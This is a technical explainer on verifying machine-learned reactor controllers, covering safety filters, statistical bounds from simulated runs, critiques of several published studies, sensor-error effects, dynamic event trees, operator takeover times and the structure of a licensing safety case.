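Both a safety filter and a protection system can overrule the controller, but they work differently.

| | Safety filter | Protection system |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before a command reaches the actuator | After a reading passes its setpoint |
| What it compares | Predicted states with limits | Measured values with setpoints |
| What it needs while running | Plant model, state estimate and substitute commands | Sensors and fixed logic |
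| What it does | Passes, adjusts or replaces the command | Trips the reactor and starts safety equipment |
| What it covers | Commands that go through it | Any event that moves a trip variable past its setpoint |

A filter can prevent some dangerous changes that cause no trip. In the AP1000 dilution case, the automatic rod control kept power steady while the plant slowly lost its shutdown margin. A barrier filter could define h as the shutdown margin in excess of the required minimum and limit the rate of dilution to αh. At Westinghouse's highest rate of 0.8 pcm a second, and with α set at 10 per hour, the filter would start to slow the dilution when the margin was 288 pcm above the minimum. This would work if the controller had ordered the dilution, but not if a valve had stuck open, because the filter can block only commands.

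The protection system can respond to a stuck valve or a broken pipe if the event affects a trip variable. Its logic is also much simpler. Even the combined temperature and pressure trip only evaluates a formula and compares the result with a measurement, whereas a predictive filter may have to solve a large optimisation problem on time at every step.

The filter therefore cannot replace the protection system, and the two need to be independent. If they share a sensor, one false reading could cause errors in both. Under the Oak Ridge requirements, a filter inside the autonomous controller could not perform a safety function, so the protection system would have to keep the reactor safe even if the filter let every command through.

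## How have learned controllers behaved on simulated reactors?

Researchers have tested several learned controllers on simulated reactors, in one case with a filter, and recorded whether the controller stayed within a limit or reached a target. These tests sample the reachable set but do not bound it. What they can show depends on the number of runs and how the researchers chose them.

### How much a clean record proves

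Suppose that every run has the same chance p of a violation and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5 per cent, an analyst can reject that value of p with 95 per cent confidence. The largest value that survives is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The last column below applies this to a plant that follows load all year, which amounts to about 183 runs of 48 hours.

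| Runs with no violation | Highest violation rate per run (95% confidence) | Violations per year this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5.4 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.27 |
| 547,000 | 0.00055% | 0.001 |

If some runs break the limit, the bound is higher. For example, four violations in 1,000 runs are consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.9 per cent.

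Ruling out a rate above one violation per 1,000 years therefore takes about 547,000 clean runs. Simulating 48 hours of the filtered controller described next took about 46 seconds on one processor core, so 290 cores could finish the job in a day. It is harder to satisfy the assumptions that the policy stays the same, the simulator is accurate, and the real plant meets the same mix of demands and starting states as the simulated one.

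### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Beja-Battais and colleagues, at Université Paris-Saclay and Framatome, trained the boron-control networks that earlier sections used as an example. In a longer study, *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, the same three researchers trained each network design 20 times from different random seeds and added harder tests and a filter.

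The model divides the simulated core into six slices from top to bottom and tracks iodine, xenon and power in each. It also tracks the boron concentration in the make-up system and in the coolant, the heat content of the coolant entering the core, and the rod position. For each half hour ahead, the optimiser chooses three boration or dilution rates, one for each ten-minute interval, to keep the axial offset close to its target and never more than 5 percentage points away.

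The researchers wanted a substitute for the optimiser because it can take up to a minute to find a single solution on a workstation processor, and they expect the computers inside a plant to be much slower. A trained network produces a solution almost instantly.

The researchers collected about 80,000 examples of the optimiser's decisions from about 260 simulated 48-hour runs. They then let each network control the plant, recorded what the optimiser would have done in the resulting states, and added these examples to the training data, for a total of about 115,000. Without this step, a network would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

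The study compares four designs. Two feed all the inputs into one shared block of neurons, with 64 or 128 neurons per layer. The other two have separate blocks for the slow variables, the fast variables and the demand forecast, and a final block combines the results. One of these is also trained with a penalty for features that duplicate each other within a block.

The researchers tested every network on 500 familiar transients, each lasting 48 hours, which came from the same random generator as the training data. They also used 175 unfamiliar transients, in which the power demand suddenly reverses while the plant is changing power. This could happen if a grid operator cancelled a planned increase within the last half hour and asked for a decrease instead. The table shows the share of runs that stayed within the 5-point limit throughout, averaged over the 20 seeds.

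| Design | Imitation error | Familiar, network alone | Familiar, with check | Unfamiliar, network alone | Unfamiliar, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, 64 | 0.99% | 94.2% | 99.8% | 10.2% | 98.7% |
| Shared, 128 | 0.88% | 93.6% | 99.8% | 11.8% | 98.7% |
| Separate | 0.70% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 24.8% | 98.6% |
| Separate, with penalty | 0.75% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 25.6% | 98.5% |

On familiar transients, the networks alone would break the limit about 5 to 12 times a year at a plant that followed load continuously. Beja-Battais and colleagues describe most of these violations as relatively small. On unfamiliar transients, the networks failed in at least three runs out of four. The plant could have met the demand, since the optimiser could follow all of these transients, but the networks had not been trained on sudden reversals.

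The results also varied between networks of the same design. For the separate design without the penalty, the share of unfamiliar transients kept within the limit had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points across the 20 seeds. A plant would install one network, so the average over 20 is a poor guide to how that one would perform. The 10,000 runs are also not independent, because every network was tested on the same 500 transients.

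Both test sets contain only transients that the optimiser can follow within the limit. The percentages therefore measure how well the networks replace the optimiser, and the violation rate over all grid demands could be higher. The researchers also tested 500 aggressive transients that even the optimiser cannot follow within the limit. On these, the networks alone exceeded the limit by 20 to 44 per cent more than the optimiser did. When the demand also reversed suddenly, their violations were 10 to 24 times as large as the optimiser's.

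### What the check added

The check is a predictive filter without a final safe set. It simulates the network's planned commands over the next 30 minutes and passes them if the axial offset stays within its limit at every step. Otherwise, the optimiser computes a new plan.

The check rejected the network's plan at about 1.6 per cent of time steps on familiar transients and 3.1 per cent on unfamiliar ones, but it raised the share of successful runs on the unfamiliar set from at most 26 per cent to about 98.6 per cent. One bad half hour is enough to make a 48-hour run fail, and correcting a few commands early kept the plant out of states where the network would have made more mistakes. A simulated run took about 46 seconds with the check, 20 with the network alone and 312 with the optimiser.

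On transients the optimiser could not follow, violations with the check were about as large as the optimiser's. The check can replace a bad boron command but cannot override the grid's demand.

With the check, a plant that met only familiar transients would break the limit about once every three to five years. If every transient were unfamiliar, it would break the limit two or three times a year. The number of unfamiliar transients limits what this test can prove, because even 175 runs without a violation could not rule out a failure rate of 1.7 per cent.

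Some runs still fail with the check in place, so it does not guarantee that the plant stays within the limit. The optimiser alone can follow every transient in both sets, so in the failed runs the network must have used commands that the check approved to bring the plant to a state where the optimiser no longer found a way to stay within the limit. A 30-minute simulation can miss such states, especially because xenon takes hours to respond.

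Ruling them out would require a final safe set, which the researchers consider infeasible for this 22-variable system. They also limit the optimiser to 30 iterations for speed, so it may sometimes have stopped before finding a safe plan that existed.

The check also relies on its model of the plant. In these tests, the plant was a simulation built on the same equations, so the check's predictions were about as accurate as they could be. A real plant would differ from the model. Even if the model's physics were perfect, a plan could fail when the grid operator reverses a demand at short notice, because the check approved the plan for a different schedule.

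Beja-Battais and colleagues tested the safer arrangement described earlier, in which the network only gives the optimiser a first guess. They found no violations in 1,000 runs for three of the four designs, so the true violation rate for those designs could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. The fourth design had four violations. This arrangement saved only about 15 per cent of the computing time. The test runs came from the same generator as the training data, so they don't show how the arrangement would handle sudden reversals.

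### Why better imitation did not mean fewer violations

In the first study, imitation error was a poor guide to whether a network kept the plant within its limit. Engineers usually judge an imitating network by this error, which measures how closely its commands match the original controller's. The network with the smallest error, 0.68 per cent, met the limit in 95.3 per cent of runs. Another, with an error of 0.78 per cent, met it in 97.8 per cent of runs, while a third, with an error of 0.80 per cent, met it in only 94.1 per cent.

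Those figures could partly reflect luck in training, and the 20-seed study weakens the contrast. In that study, the separate designs were more accurate than the shared ones and better at meeting the limit. But doubling the width of the shared network reduced its imitation error from 0.99 to 0.88 per cent without making it better at meeting the limit.

An average error doesn't show when the errors occur. Half an hour is about 1 per cent of a 48-hour run, so a network can give poor commands throughout a difficult half hour and still have a low average error. The 5-point limit, however, depends on the worst moment. On familiar transients, the check rejected plans from all four designs at almost the same rate, between 1.56 and 1.59 per cent, although the designs differed in accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that a few intrinsically hard situations cause most rejections.

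The network's mistakes also change the states it must respond to later. A slightly wrong dilution rate alters the boron concentration slightly, so the network must choose its next command in a state the optimiser might never have reached. An error measured on the optimiser's own trajectories does not include this effect.

### A language model that moves control rods

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to write control-rod commands. The model takes a line of text giving the present power and the target power, and outputs a position, a time and a speed for each of two rod banks. A pressurised-water reactor simulator then carries out the command, and the researchers compare the final power with the target.

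The model writes one command per run and receives no readings while the power is changing, so it cannot correct an error. Lee and colleagues call their tests "closed-loop" because they check the result in a simulator, not because the controller responds to feedback. They trained three versions and tested each on 2,000 runs, with requested power changes of up to 50 per cent.

| Training examples | Final power within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
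|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

The version with the most training never missed by more than 10 per cent in testing. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of misses that large could still be as high as 0.15 per cent per command. At that rate, a plant that changed power ten times a day would have five or six a year.

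The 10 per cent tolerance is also generous for small changes, because a controller that does nothing will pass if the target is only 8 per cent away. The model did worst on these small changes. All 53 of its misses by more than 5 per cent came when the requested change was under 10 per cent, and nearly all came from the 75 runs in which it moved both rod banks at the same time. Lee and colleagues give the worst error as under 2 per cent, which cannot be right if 53 runs missed by more than 5 per cent.

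A more serious gap for a safety claim is that only the final power counts toward passing. A run passes even if the power overshoots on the way, the coolant becomes too hot or the axial offset leaves its range. The tests therefore provide no evidence about whether the plant stayed within its limits during the run.

In the main tests, the two banks always started at 180 and 100 steps. Lee and colleagues then trained another version of the controller on both these starting positions and their mirror image. From the original positions, this version came within 5 per cent of the target in 99.6 per cent of runs, with a largest error of 10.5 per cent. From the mirrored positions, it did so in 90.3 per cent of runs, with a largest error of 21.2 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the core's geometry, which gives one bank more effect on reactivity than the other. Good results from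 one starting state are therefore weak evidence about another, even when the controller was trained on both.

The comparison with conventional control is also limited, because the simulator accepts only one command per run and so rules out feedback. A simple formula that moved the rods in proportion to the requested change came within 5 per cent in 40.7 per cent of runs, and a version with six different settings did so in 75.8 per cent. An ordinary controller that measures power and keeps adjusting the rods might do much better.

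This study is further evidence that how closely a model's commands match examples is a poor measure of how well it controls a reactor. When Lee and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 examples, the model's rod positions came hardly any closer to those in held-out examples. When only the first bank moved, the average error fell from 27.4 to 27.0 steps. But the share of runs within 5 per cent of the target power rose from 83.9 to 97.4 per cent. Many different rod movements lead to the same final power, so a command can differ from the example and still work.

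Random sampling may not be necessary, because the target power is the only input that varies in the main tests. The present power and the starting rod positions stay fixed. If the program wrote targets to four decimal places, there would be only about 10,000 possible inputs between half and one and a half times the present power. With randomness in the model's word choice switched off, the researchers could simulate every input and record the whole transient. That would give the exact policy set for this simulator and starting state, without requiring knowledge of the language model's internal workings. The method would become impractical if the input included several plant readings, because each new reading multiplies the number of cases.

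Lee and colleagues present the model as a source of proposed commands for other systems to verify and monitor, not as a safety system.

### Reinforcement learning and fixed test scenarios

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Tunkle and colleagues used it for the microreactor drums described earlier. *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control* (Ibrahim and Lim, 2025) cites that work as a prototype that follows load better than a PID controller, the standard industrial type. A PID controller responds to the present error, its running total and its rate of change. Ibrahim and Lim argue that such studies show good performance but do not supply the evidence a regulator needs.

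Their own framework replaces random tests with eight fixed 600-second scenarios and sets the pass marks in advance. The scenarios include steady demand, gradual and sudden load increases, sensor noise, drifting plant parameters, a sequence of faults, and several disturbances combined. To pass, a controller must stay within the safety limits throughout, keep turbine overspeed to 5 per cent, and reach minimum scores for stability and load following.

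Ibrahim and Lim trained a reinforcement-learning controller to operate the valve that admits steam to the turbine. Training lasted 15 million steps of 0.05 seconds, or almost nine days of simulated operation. In their main test, the controller passed all eight scenarios, while a PID controller and a fuzzy-logic controller each failed some of the most severe ones.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply here because the researchers chose the scenarios instead of drawing them at random. Repeating a scenario adds no information, since the same inputs always give the same result. Even if the eight scenarios had been a random sample, passing all of them would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. The training had also included most of the same types of disturbance, so the test shows little about how the controller handles unfamiliar ones. Fixed scenarios are still useful for comparing controllers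 under identical conditions, or for checking whether retraining has made a controller worse.

Some results are weaker than the conclusions drawn from them. In a further check at 80 per cent power, the learned controller's average overall score was about 0.78, below the framework's pass mark of 0.90, yet Ibrahim and Lim conclude that it passed at both power levels. The frequency limit was also very loose. The simulated plant trips only if the grid frequency falls from its normal 60 Hz to 49 Hz, and the median low point was between 58.9 and 59.0 Hz for all three controllers.

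The largest problem is the reactor model. To isolate the controller's behaviour, Ibrahim and Lim set the effects of fuel and coolant temperature on reactivity to zero. No rods or boron change the reactivity either. By the published equations, a reactor that starts at steady power then stays at that power whatever the controller does with the steam valve. The coolant also gives up its heat to a sink at a fixed 270 °C, so the valve has no effect on temperatures in the core. At the model's full power of 1,000 megawatts, the fuel settles at

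270 + 1000/20 + 1000/2 = 820 °C

where 20 and 2 are the megawatts of heat that flow per degree of difference, first from coolant to sink and then from fuel to coolant. The limit is 1,500 °C.

Unless a scenario changes the plant's own parameters, the any-command set of this reactor is therefore a single state, and even a controller that moved the valve at random would pass the fuel-temperature test. In a real pressurised-water reactor, power follows the demand for steam. The scores are therefore evidence about turbine control, but not about whether the controller keeps a reactor within its limits. Ibrahim and Lim plan to restore the temperature feedback and add safety filters and reachable-set calculations in later work.

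## What if the instruments, the equipment or the model are wrong?

Temperature had no effect on reactivity in Ibrahim and Lim's simulated reactor. A proof that its fuel stays below 1,500 °C would be correct, but useless for a real core. Every reachable set describes a model, and it covers the plant only while six assumptions hold:

- The plant starts in one of the assumed starting states.
- The actuators do what the commands tell them to do.
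- Disturbances stay within their assumed bounds.
- The equations match the plant's physics throughout the life of the fuel.
- The software is the version that the analyst studied.
- Nothing outside the model can move an actuator.

The one-temperature example shows what happens when each assumption fails. Its limit is 5 °C from the target. The table gives the largest deviation the plant can approach in the long run, under the policy v = −0.1x and under any command of up to 0.5 °C per minute.

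| What goes wrong | Policy (°C) | Any command (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 6 |
| The plant starts 4 °C from target instead of 2 | 0.5, after starting at 4 | 6, passing 5 after 6.9 minutes instead of 13.9 |
| The actuator sticks at full heating | 6 | 6 |
| The disturbance reaches 0.3 °C per minute instead of 0.1 | 1.5 | 8 |
| The plant's own feedback is half as strong | 0.67 | 12 |
| A software update reverses the policy's response | 6 | 6 |
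| Other equipment can add 0.4 °C per minute | 2.5 | 10 |

The any-command set covers any software, and it includes a stuck actuator because a stuck actuator is the same as a constant command. But the set depends heavily on the physics model, since only the plant's own feedback opposes the commands. The policy tolerates errors in the physics model much better because it keeps correcting the temperature, but it fails if the actuator or the software fails. A safety filter also needs a working actuator, or its substitute command has no effect.

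A reactor's starting state is hard to know because the controller has to estimate xenon from the power history. Suppose a controller restarts without that history six hours after the cut to half power described earlier, and assumes that xenon has already settled. It would underestimate by about 1,100 pcm how much reactivity xenon is suppressing.

The reactor's response to temperature also changes as the fuel ages. Less boron remains in the water late in the cycle, so cooling the water adds more reactivity. If the moderator temperature coefficient went from −5 to −30 pcm per °F, for instance, a 10 °F drop would add 300 pcm instead of 50. The analyst can let the coefficient take any value in that range, which enlarges the reachable set, or recalculate the set several times during the cycle.

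### A sensor that reads 1 °C low

Suppose the temperature sensor in the example reads 1 °C low. The policy responds to x − 1 instead of x, so the equation becomes

dx/dt = −0.2x + 0.1 + d

The deviation settles between 0 and 1 instead of between −0.5 and 0.5 °C. This does no harm, because the policy keeps the plant far from its limit.

The error matters much more if the controller misbehaves and the plant depends on the filter. The barrier filter with α = 0.5 allows commands up to 2.4 − 0.4y, where y is the reading. With y = x − 1, the limit becomes 2.8 − 0.4x. If the controller keeps demanding full heating and the disturbance adds to it, the temperature settles at 5.8 °C while the sensor shows 4.8 °C. With no filter, it would approach 6 °C. The filter that orders full cooling at a reading of 5 °C would do nothing, because the true temperature would have to reach 6 °C first.

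*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes two kinds of guarantee that a barrier filter can give when the state estimate has a known maximum error. The filter can keep the plant inside the original safe set, or only inside a larger set whose size the designer can calculate. Here the larger set extends to 5.8 °C.

To keep the original limit, the filter must treat the reading as a range of possible temperatures. If the error can be 1 °C either way, a reading of 3 °C means a true value between 2 and 4. The filter then allows only commands that are safe for the whole range:

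v ≤ 2.4 − 0.4(y + 1) = 2.0 − 0.4y

It starts to reduce full heating at a reading of 3.75 °C instead of 4.75 °C. If the sensor reads 1 °C low, the true temperature now stops at exactly 5 °C. But the temperature stops at 4.2 °C if the sensor is accurate and at 3.4 °C if it reads 1 °C high, so the plant loses some of its operating range even when nothing is wrong.

The range of readings at which the plant is certainly within its limits shrinks from 10 °C wide to 8 °C. If each of eight variables lost a fifth of its range, 17 per cent of the original volume would remain.

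When errors are large, there may be no command that is safe for every state the reactor could be in. For example, if the axial offset could be either too high or too low, the two cases might call for opposite rod movements. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) finds that requiring one command to work for the whole range of possible states can make a filter overly conservative, and looks for a less restrictive method.

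### Four years of wrong flow readings

Two nuclear plants in Illinois, Byron and Braidwood, had this kind of error. Operators calculate a reactor's heat output partly from the flow of feedwater to the steam generators. If the flow reading is too low, so is the calculated power, and the true power can exceed the licensed limit while the display shows 100 per cent.

According to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), both plants installed ultrasonic flow meters in 1999 to correct readings from their older meters, which lose accuracy as deposits build up. Questions arose in late 2002 because some signals looked abnormal and, at one Byron unit, the total flow didn't match the sum of the flows in the four lines. Tests in 2003 showed that the ultrasonic meters could let the reactors run above their licensed power. The NRC recorded a possible excess of about 0.6 per cent at Byron's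 second unit and later rated the inspection finding as having very low safety significance.

A filter that used the same readings would have had the same error. Comparing the old meters with the new ones might not have revealed the error, because the plant had adjusted the old meters to match the new ones.

Measurement error can limit how much power a nuclear plant is licensed to produce. An NRC rule used to require certain accident analyses to assume 102 per cent of licensed power, to allow for error in measuring that power. NRC's *Guidance on the Content of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate Applications* (2002) explains that, since 2000, a plant with better flow measurement has been able to justify a smaller allowance and apply to raise its power by the difference. With a meter accurate to 0.5 per cent, the increase could be up to 1.5 per cent.

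Better measurement allowed one unit of the Catawba plant to raise its power by 1.7 per cent, from 1,167 to 1,187 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Approves Measurement-Related Uprate at Duke Energy’s Catawba Reactor*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC approved a similar increase at Fort Calhoun in January 2004, from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat, but reversed it in May because the same make of ultrasonic meter might be inaccurate. World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves US plant uprates* (2014) reports that Byron and Braidwood eventually gained 1.6 per cent through more accurate flow measurement.

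### Failures as extra modes

Analysts can include equipment failures by adding modes to the hybrid automaton. The temperature example would have one mode where the actuator works and others where it is stuck at full heating, at full cooling or at zero. A failure can happen at any time, so the guard on each switch to a stuck mode is always true.

One calculation can cover every possible failure time. Once the plant has settled, the policy keeps it within 0.5 °C of the target. If the actuator then sticks at full heating, the upper bound is

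x(t) = 6 − 5.5e^(−0.1t)

where t is the number of minutes since the failure. The temperature can reach its limit after 17.0 minutes, whether the failure happens today or next year.

Combinations of failures are harder to handle. Suppose that ten components can each fail in two ways, and the analyst divides a 48-hour run into hours. The analyst then has 960 single failures to consider, about 415,000 pairs and about 106 million triples. Most of these combinations are extremely unlikely, but a reachable set doesn't distinguish a state that requires three independent failures from one that the plant enters every day.

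### Dynamic event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents will happen and how severe they will be. In a conventional event tree, analysts start with one failure, consider in a fixed order whether each safety system works, and multiply the probabilities along each branch. Parhizkar (2022), in *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, points out that the order of events also depends on their timing and on the state of the process when something fails.

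A dynamic event tree includes this by running a plant simulation alongside the tree:

1. The simulation runs until something calls for a branch, such as a pressure that should open a valve.
2. The program saves the plant state and creates one branch for each outcome, with its probability.
3. The simulation continues separately along each branch, and the program multiplies the probabilities as it goes.
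4. A branch ends when the plant is safe, when it breaks a limit, or when the branch's probability falls below a cut-off.

Suppose the actuator in the temperature example sticks at full heating once in 100 years, and an alarm sounds at a reading of 4 °C. The temperature takes another 6.9 minutes to reach the 5 °C limit. If a person fails to stop the heating in that time one time in ten, the temperature exceeds the limit about once in 1,000 years.

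Now suppose that the sensor reads 1 °C low 5 per cent of the time. On that branch, the alarm sounds when the true temperature is already 5 °C, so the person has no time and always fails. The total becomes

0.01 × (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.00145 times a year

The branch with the faulty sensor contributes about a third of this, so improving the sensor would be worthwhile. An event tree that gave the person the same chance of success on every branch would not show the sensor's importance.

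Dropping branches below the cut-off can lead the analyst to underestimate risk, and according to Parhizkar, one early method underestimates the probability of failure for this reason. If a program drops 1,000 branches with a probability of 5 in 10 billion each, it discards a total of 5 in 10 million, which may exceed the probability of a branch it kept. The analyst can guard against this by adding up the discarded probability and counting all of it as failure.

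*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes a similar combination in which the risk model supplies component failures and control actions, and a plant simulation predicts their consequences. A reachable set can also show that a group of event-tree branches is safe without a simulation of each one, and the event tree can show which of the remaining states are likely enough to matter.

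### Idaho National Laboratory's work

Event trees need failure probabilities, which are hard to obtain for software. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the approach that Idaho National Laboratory has developed for the US Department of Energy. The approach identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely each fault is, and assesses its effect on the plant. One of its tools estimates the probability of a software failure from the mistakes developers may make and the chance that reviewers will miss them.

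The framework emphasises common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several pieces of equipment at once. If two independent channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, they fail together about once in a million. If they share 5 per cent of their failures because they run the same software, they fail together about once in 20,000. A controller and filter that share code can also fail together. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026), a study for the NRC, still describes both common-cause failures and component reliability as difficult to assess.

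Shorthill and colleagues tested DARE, a method that checks during operation whether each of a neural network's predictions resembles the training data. They tested it on a network that predicts the highest temperature at the centre of the fuel in EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor. Instruments generally can't measure this temperature, so the network estimates it from the coolant's flow and temperature. The researchers trained the network on 125 simulated accidents in which one of two pumps slows down. They counted a prediction as correct if it came within 10 °C of the simulated value.

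DARE compares the network's inputs and its prediction with the nearest training examples, and calculates a score:

r = Q × (K₁ + K₂ + K₃) / 3

Q measures how well the network performs on its training data, and was set to 1 in these tests. Each K is 1 for an exact match and falls towards zero as the difference grows. The system accepts the prediction if r is at least 0.5. With the settings in the main tests, three examples that each differ only by 4.3 °C in one temperature would give an r of about 0.5.

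The researchers tested the method on three groups of 255 simulated accidents, with 510,000 predictions in each group.

| Test accidents | Wrong predictions without DARE | Wrong predictions accepted with DARE | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 16% | 0 | 10.8% |
| Including hotter fuel | 21% | 0 | 68.4% as published, about 60% by the counts |
| Including colder fuel | 24% | 0 | 46.0% |

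The published figure for the hotter group is calculated as if every rejected prediction were correct, although the researchers counted 108,590 wrong predictions without DARE. Even with the wrong predictions excluded, DARE rejected most of the correct ones in the more severe accidents. A controller that relied on this network would need another source of information when the fuel was hottest.

The absence of accepted errors in 510,000 predictions is less conclusive than it would be if the predictions were independent, because many come from the same accident. By the 3/n rule, 255 accidents without an accepted error are consistent with such errors occurring in up to about 1.2 per cent of accidents. When the researchers tuned the settings to reject fewer correct predictions, some errors were accepted. The text reports about 500, but the table reports 2 per cent of accepted predictions, which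 would be about 8,000.

They also simulated a coolant sensor that drifts upwards by 0.1 °C per second. During one pump failure, DARE rejected all 1,310 wrong predictions and also 376 of the 691 correct ones. But it wouldn't detect a sensor that reads 1 °C low. If the inputs and prediction otherwise matched the training examples exactly, a difference of 1 °C in one temperature would lower the score only to about 0.85.

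### Checking the assumptions during operation

A plant can check several of the assumptions directly. It can compare an actuator's measured position with the command and verify that the installed software is the approved version. It can also compare each new measurement with the model's prediction. If the difference exceeds the bound used in the proof, such as the one based on plant data at München Süd, the proof no longer applies.

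This comparison can miss a steady sensor error. In the temperature example, a sensor that reads 1 °C low makes the plant appear to follow

dy/dt = −0.1y + v + (d − 0.1)

The sensor error looks exactly like a cooling disturbance of 0.1 °C per minute. When a real disturbance of the same size heats the plant, the two cancel and the readings match the model exactly. The error is therefore hardest to detect when the disturbance is pushing the plant towards its upper limit. In that case, even readings that are 2 °C too low would be consistent with the assumed disturbance bounds.

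A second sensor would reveal an error in the first, and a third would show which of the two is wrong, provided the sensors don't share the fault. The checks must also be frequent enough to catch drift. A sensor that drifts by 0.1 °C per second is wrong by 6 °C after a minute, so checking it once a minute doesn't justify assuming a maximum error of 1 °C.

Researchers have also trained networks to recognise abnormal readings. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) proposes one as a diagnostic module for the autonomous control system of a real reactor. The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its inputs and reproduces unusual ones poorly. The researchers note that real-world data are lacking and abnormal events are rare.

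When a check fails, the filter can allow for a larger error and restrict the controller further, or switch to a safe set calculated for the failed equipment. If neither is possible, the plant has to trip or hand control to a person.

### How long a person has to take over

A reachable set gives the shortest time in which the plant could reach a limit, while ordinary simulation gives the time only for the cases the analyst runs. In one NRC-published study, analysts used the simulation program RELAP5 to estimate how much time operators would have to act in three selected cases.

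In the temperature example, with the actuator stuck at full heating, the time left depends on the reading that sets off the alarm:

| Reading at the alarm (°C) | Minutes left, accurate sensor | Minutes left, sensor 1 °C low |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 0 |

The person has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, choose an action and carry it out within the time available, with some margin. The time available depends on when counting starts. In 2008, a reviewer of an industry paper in the NRC files asked whether the paper's 30 minutes ran from the start of an event or from its detection. If the actuator sticks when the plant is 0.5 °C above target, the plant reaches the limit 17 minutes after the failure but only 6.9 minutes after an alarm at 4 °C.

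Designers also need evidence of how long people take to respond. GlobalSpec describes an American standard that requires plant designs to allow for response times based on observation. In draft guidance, the NRC asks for timed demonstrations of manual actions during a fire. The agency also revised its draft guidance on relying on operators when digital systems fail, after commenters asked how to treat uncertainty in the time available and the time required.

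Transferring control between the AI and a person can itself go wrong. The AI may ask for help too late, for example, or the person may take over without understanding the plant's condition. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) examines these failures and cites a 2010 incident at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, when an operator did not complete the switch from automatic to manual rod control and power rose excessively within about 40 seconds.

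The reachable-set calculation should therefore include the handover, when the old command may still be in effect and nobody is correcting it. In the temperature example, a settled policy never commands more than 0.05 °C per minute. If that command stays frozen, the deviation can approach only

(0.05 + 0.1) / 0.1 = 1.5 °C

The person then has as long as they need. A command frozen at full heating could leave them as little as 17 minutes.

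The person must also act early enough for the action to work. If cooling takes 2 minutes to have an effect, an alarm 6.9 minutes before the limit leaves 4.9 minutes to act. The delay can be longer than the time left, as it was for new boron in the earlier xenon example. An operator who took over just after the return to full power in that example would already be too late to keep every reading within limits, although none had exceeded them yet.

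## How would the analysis support a safety case, and what do regulators ask for?

To get an autonomous controller licensed, a designer has to turn these calculations and the assumptions behind them into an argument that a regulator can check. British engineers call this argument a safety case. It consists of claims about the plant, evidence for each claim, and the reasoning that connects them. American applicants make much of the same argument in the safety analysis report they send to the NRC.

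### A worked safety case

The safety case's top claim could be that the plant stays in states covered by its accident analysis while the controller runs it. These states lie inside the permitted region, because accident analyses assume that the plant starts within its limiting conditions for operation. But the accident analysis may not cover every state there. For example, it may assume that feedwater control keeps working during a rod fault, which is doubtful if one controller runs both the feedwater and the rods.

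Equipment fails, so the designer also has to state how often the claim may fail. Suppose the target is at most one excursion from the covered states in 1,000 years of operation. The case might then look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The accident analysis covers the states claimed for it | Accidents end acceptably even from the worst of these states | Accident analysis, including several bad commands at once |
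| No command can cause harm before protective equipment acts | Actuator limits bound how fast the plant can change | Any-command set, tests of the actuator limits and trip times |
| The plant stays in covered states whatever the controller proposes | The filter passes a command only if the plant can still be kept within limits afterwards | Filtered set, qualification of the filter software |
| The filter seldom has to step in | The policy keeps the plant well inside its limits | Policy set if a tool can compute it, otherwise tests |
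| The calculations describe the real plant | Errors and disturbances stay within their assumed bounds, and checks detect when they don't | Plant records, sensor tests, failure data |
| If the controller and filter fail, the plant shuts down and stays cool | Separate equipment does this without the controller | Accident analysis, reliability data for shutdown and cooling |

The any-command set shows how much time protective equipment has to act. It can also show that the plant never reaches a limit, but only if the hardware restricts the commands tightly enough.

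The filtered set supports the claim that the plant stays in covered states. That claim also needs evidence about the sensors, because a false reading can let the plant exceed its limit even when the filter is working.

The policy set indicates how much the filter will have to intervene. In the one-temperature example, a settled policy never comes near the point where the filter acts. For a large neural network, the designer has only test results. In Beja-Battais and colleagues' study, for example, the check rejected the network's plan at 1.6 per cent of time steps. Such a figure helps to estimate how much the plant will depend on the filter, but it does not prove a bound.

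The other claims need different evidence, because a reachable set doesn't show how often a valve sticks, whether the model's error stays within its bound, or whether the rods will fall when the protection system releases them.

### Placing no safety claim on the AI

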